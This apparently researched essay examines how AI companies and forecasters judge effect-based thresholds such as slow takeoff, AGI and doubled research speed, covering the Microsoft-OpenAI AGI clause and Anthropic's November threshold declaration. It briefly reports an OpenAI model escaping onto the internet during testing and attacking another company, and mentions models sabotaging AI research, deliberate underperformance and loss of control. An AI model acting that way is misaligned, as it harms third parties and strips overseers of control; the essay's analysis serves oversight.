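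Regulation could also make the test misleading. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Very strong AI might then exist for years without doubling output over any four-year period.

Even a clear result may come too late. If growth in the invented timeline rises to 45% in 2038, output will have more than doubled over the four years from 2035 to 2038, without doubling in any single year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, but people had already lost control seven years earlier.

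Kokotajlo would prefer to measure how gradual takeoff is by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, how worried people are, and how many groups have advanced AI. Those conditions matter more for safety but are harder to measure. He also agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better guide than world output. Investors can respond to effects they expect, so share prices may rise years before output does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up their programmers to forecast when AI will automate coding.

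### Models that the public can't use

Revenue may not reflect what companies' best models can do, because those models may not be for sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but there is some public evidence of what these models can do. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

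That proof was a historic achievement in mathematics, yet it added almost nothing to world output. Growth, wages, sales and user numbers mostly reflect what people do with the models available to them. If a company uses a new model only for its own research, the economic effects won't appear until that research leads to a product. Share prices may not give much warning either, because investors can't price abilities they don't know about.

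A model can do harm even if its developer keeps it private. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that outsiders could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could sabotage further AI research. METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can withdraw a public model, but someone could steal a trained model even if nobody is using it. A system could therefore take people past the point of no return before its public release.

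How much this weakens economic signals depends on how long companies hold their models back. Competition limits the delay, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-month delay is short compared with the years that adoption may take. But if AI made research four times as fast, that delay would hide two years' worth of progress at the old pace. And if companies stopped releasing their best models, economic statistics would reflect only the effects of the weaker ones.

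A new model can also start helping to build its successor before outsiders have tried it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These waits would give people a little more time to respond, but they wouldn't make a private model's effects easier to see in economic data.

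Kokotajlo recently changed his forecast because of evidence from inside a company. He had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Then METR's assessment inside Anthropic found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues all forecast that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down.

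## What happens when a company has to decide whether an effect-based threshold is met?

Most people who define advanced AI by its effects never have to decide whether an existing system meets the definition. A few companies do, because they have signed contracts or published safety policies that require something to happen once AI reaches a certain level.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and $100 billion

Microsoft's original investment deal gave it access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI. TechRadar describes this clause as rather vague and says only OpenAI could trigger it. OpenAI's public definition of AGI didn't include a test. A more concrete standard came to light in December 2024. It was roughly $100 billion in profit, according to a timeline on the blog monkfrom.earth.

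This is a sensible standard between business partners, because accountants can measure profit and an investor mainly wants to know when it has earned enough. But profit is a poor measure of danger because it depends so much on competition. If two companies sell equally capable AI office workers and keep undercutting each other, neither may make much money, even if their systems could replace millions of people. A company with no rivals and a billion customers could make $100 billion from a harmless product by earning $100 from each. A model that a company decides not to sell because it could help someone build a weapon earns nothing.

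In October 2025 the companies changed the terms, and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would cover models developed after AGI, so much less now depended on the AGI label. But Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods would still end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that revenue sharing would also continue until verification.

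In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that their contract's definition of AGI and its process for confirming AGI had not changed. They dropped the AGI clause in April. In *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, Field describes the new deal as even less exclusive. By the time OpenAI's president spoke of "the AGI era" that September, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

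### Three thresholds for automated research

The AGI clause gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early. Safety policies create the opposite incentive, because a company that declares a threshold met takes on extra work and may have to delay its products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies that list dangerous levels of capability and the precautions each level calls for. All three include a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and each states it in two ways:

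| Company | AI that can replace researchers | AI that speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Capabilities improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level (2025) | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
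| Google DeepMind (2025) | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Progress is substantially faster than in the past |

The middle column describes what AI could do, and the last column mostly describes what has already happened. OpenAI calls its two versions a leading and a lagging indicator. It also has a lower level, "High", for AI that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as an assistant. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

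### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 covered both AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher and AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. In March 2025 the company split these into separate levels. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and requires more subjective assessments than the company would like.

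Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), doesn't mention an entry-level researcher. The company now asks whether its models could replace its entire research staff, which is a much higher threshold.

This looks like moving the goalposts, though Anthropic had already made the old threshold less important. The main requirement for crossing it was that the company set out the risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The new policy requires broader risk reports every three to six months, but outsiders no longer have a fixed point at which to ask whether Anthropic has taken the precautions it promised.

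The wording about acceleration changed too. The February version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement, and said this did not significantly change the policy. The baseline has also changed. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If that fastest pace was above the 2018–2024 average, this part of the threshold is also higher now.

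### Why doubling progress takes far more than doubling productivity

Progress in AI multiplies from year to year, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which together have the same effect as 9 times as much computing power. At double the rate, a year's progress would have the same effect as 81 times as much computing power (9 × 9).

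If computing power still grows only threefold, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company needs three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also accounts for the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, which keeps discovery from speeding up in proportion to their work. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, AI would at first have had to speed researchers up by a factor of four to nine. The required factor is perhaps ten by now, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

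In late 2025, Anthropic's heaviest users of AI were already reporting a median productivity gain of about twofold. If that figure was accurate and typical, the company had met the threshold under one reading of the February wording but was still far from it under the other.

### Staff surveys and saturated tests

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report consisted of a staff survey, internal research tasks for AI and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and most of it was not public. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about the risk. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

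METR had a particular reason to distrust surveys. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but a company that relies on its staff's impressions still may not notice if they are wrong.

Tests on fixed tasks have a different problem. Once models score very well on a test, it can't distinguish a model that is slightly more useful than its predecessor from one that can run a research programme. Anthropic's best tests had saturated in this way by August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

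### Just under two

In its August report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is found the company noticeably less convinced of this than before.

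METR was allowed to read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. The company's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

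METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The dispute about the threshold was therefore separate from the question of how dangerous the models were.

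Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that Anthropic effectively conceded several of his objections and then left its conclusions unchanged.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, gave a figure of 1.5 or more. A later card gave about 1.7, or about 1.9 with recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. Outsiders could not have made that adjustment because they didn't know how good those models were.

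On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in its system card that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The next day, the company submitted *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

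Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card was about one model and the filing was about where the company's research was heading. Anthropic's policy allows for this, because the threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a doubling.

Without the word "expect", Anthropic would probably have had to wait. It acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that it had recognised an earlier significant acceleration only after it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that impact-based labels apply only in retrospect therefore describes a practical problem for a company monitoring its own research.

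But relying on expectations makes the decision much harder to check. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material it had redacted from METR's assessment included its forecasts for future models. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable because a detailed explanation of how to double the pace of research would help others do the same.

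Where the announcement appeared may matter too. Zinner found no separate statement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company about to sell shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a known risk, so securities law may have given Anthropic a reason to speak early that its own policy did not provide.

### Did anyone measure the effect itself?

The figures near two come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic checks whether the score is rising faster than it used to. This measures actual progress, but mostly on well-specified tasks, as Brinsa notes. AI might improve twice as fast at these tasks while improving much more slowly at choosing research problems.

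The index also can't show why progress sped up. Anthropic's threshold is met only if automation, rather than more staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In August the company was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, though it believed AI was a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR's view that AI probably caused most of the acceleration is based on redacted evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

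Even with a perfect index, the company would have to decide what standard of proof to apply. The threshold of 2 is well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so this evidence isn't enough to show that the threshold has been met. But it doesn't rule that out either, so the company would have to act if its rule is to act unless it can rule the threshold out.

OpenAI used the stricter rule for cyberattacks. In July, one of its models escaped onto the internet during testing and attacked another company. OpenAI had been treating that generation of models as High. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. When OpenAI tested a later model, it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and said it was disclosing this for transparency. People can argue about what a cyber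 threshold requires, but they can test a model against it before release by having it attack a protected system, while nobody can run a similar test for a doubling in the pace of research.

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement has had less outside scrutiny. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, cyberattacks and deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement. The paper also criticises OpenAI for never defining a "superhuman" research scientist. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so the company could declare the threshold met or unmet without contradicting its own wording. Google was also judging its own research when it reported no significant acceleration in October.

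### What the decision set in motion

Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and detailed logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour. Some of this work had begun before November. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule.

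The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't use its models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, because a company that paused while others continued might leave the least careful developers in front. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

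It is unclear whether the November decision activates that promise. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decided that the threshold had been met, but it did not conclude that Mythos 5.2 had met it and hasn't named another model that does. The problem is that the promise applies to individual models, while the threshold depends on an effect that many models produce together. In any case, rivals are probably too close for the promise to apply. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although its plans for this threshold did not require a delay.

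### Turning the effect into something measurable

A company that wants to act before research speeds up needs a threshold it can measure beforehand, along with a reason to think that crossing it would lead to the effect. Cotra's calculation suggests how to find one. Suppose that algorithmic progress has to triple, as in Anthropic's example, and that the pace of discovery is proportional to labour raised to some power *a*. Then labour has to rise by a factor of 3^(1/*a*):

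| Importance of labour (*a*) | Speed-up of researchers needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 4.8 times |

A company could measure how much AI speeds up its researchers by assigning similar projects at random to people with and without the latest model. It could also test particular abilities, such as choosing experiments, which TasteVal tests. These tests would have to get harder as models improved, or they would saturate, as Anthropic's earlier ones did.

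Nobody knows the right value of *a*, so the company would have to weigh the risk of acting too early against the risk of acting too late. If it acts when researchers become five times as fast and *a* is really 0.3, it will take expensive precautions long before progress doubles. If it waits until they are nine times as fast and *a* is really 0.7, progress will already have more than doubled. The company could reduce the expense of acting early by attaching lighter precautions to a lower threshold. Anthropic's policy notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding requirements, but the current version doesn't include any for automated research.
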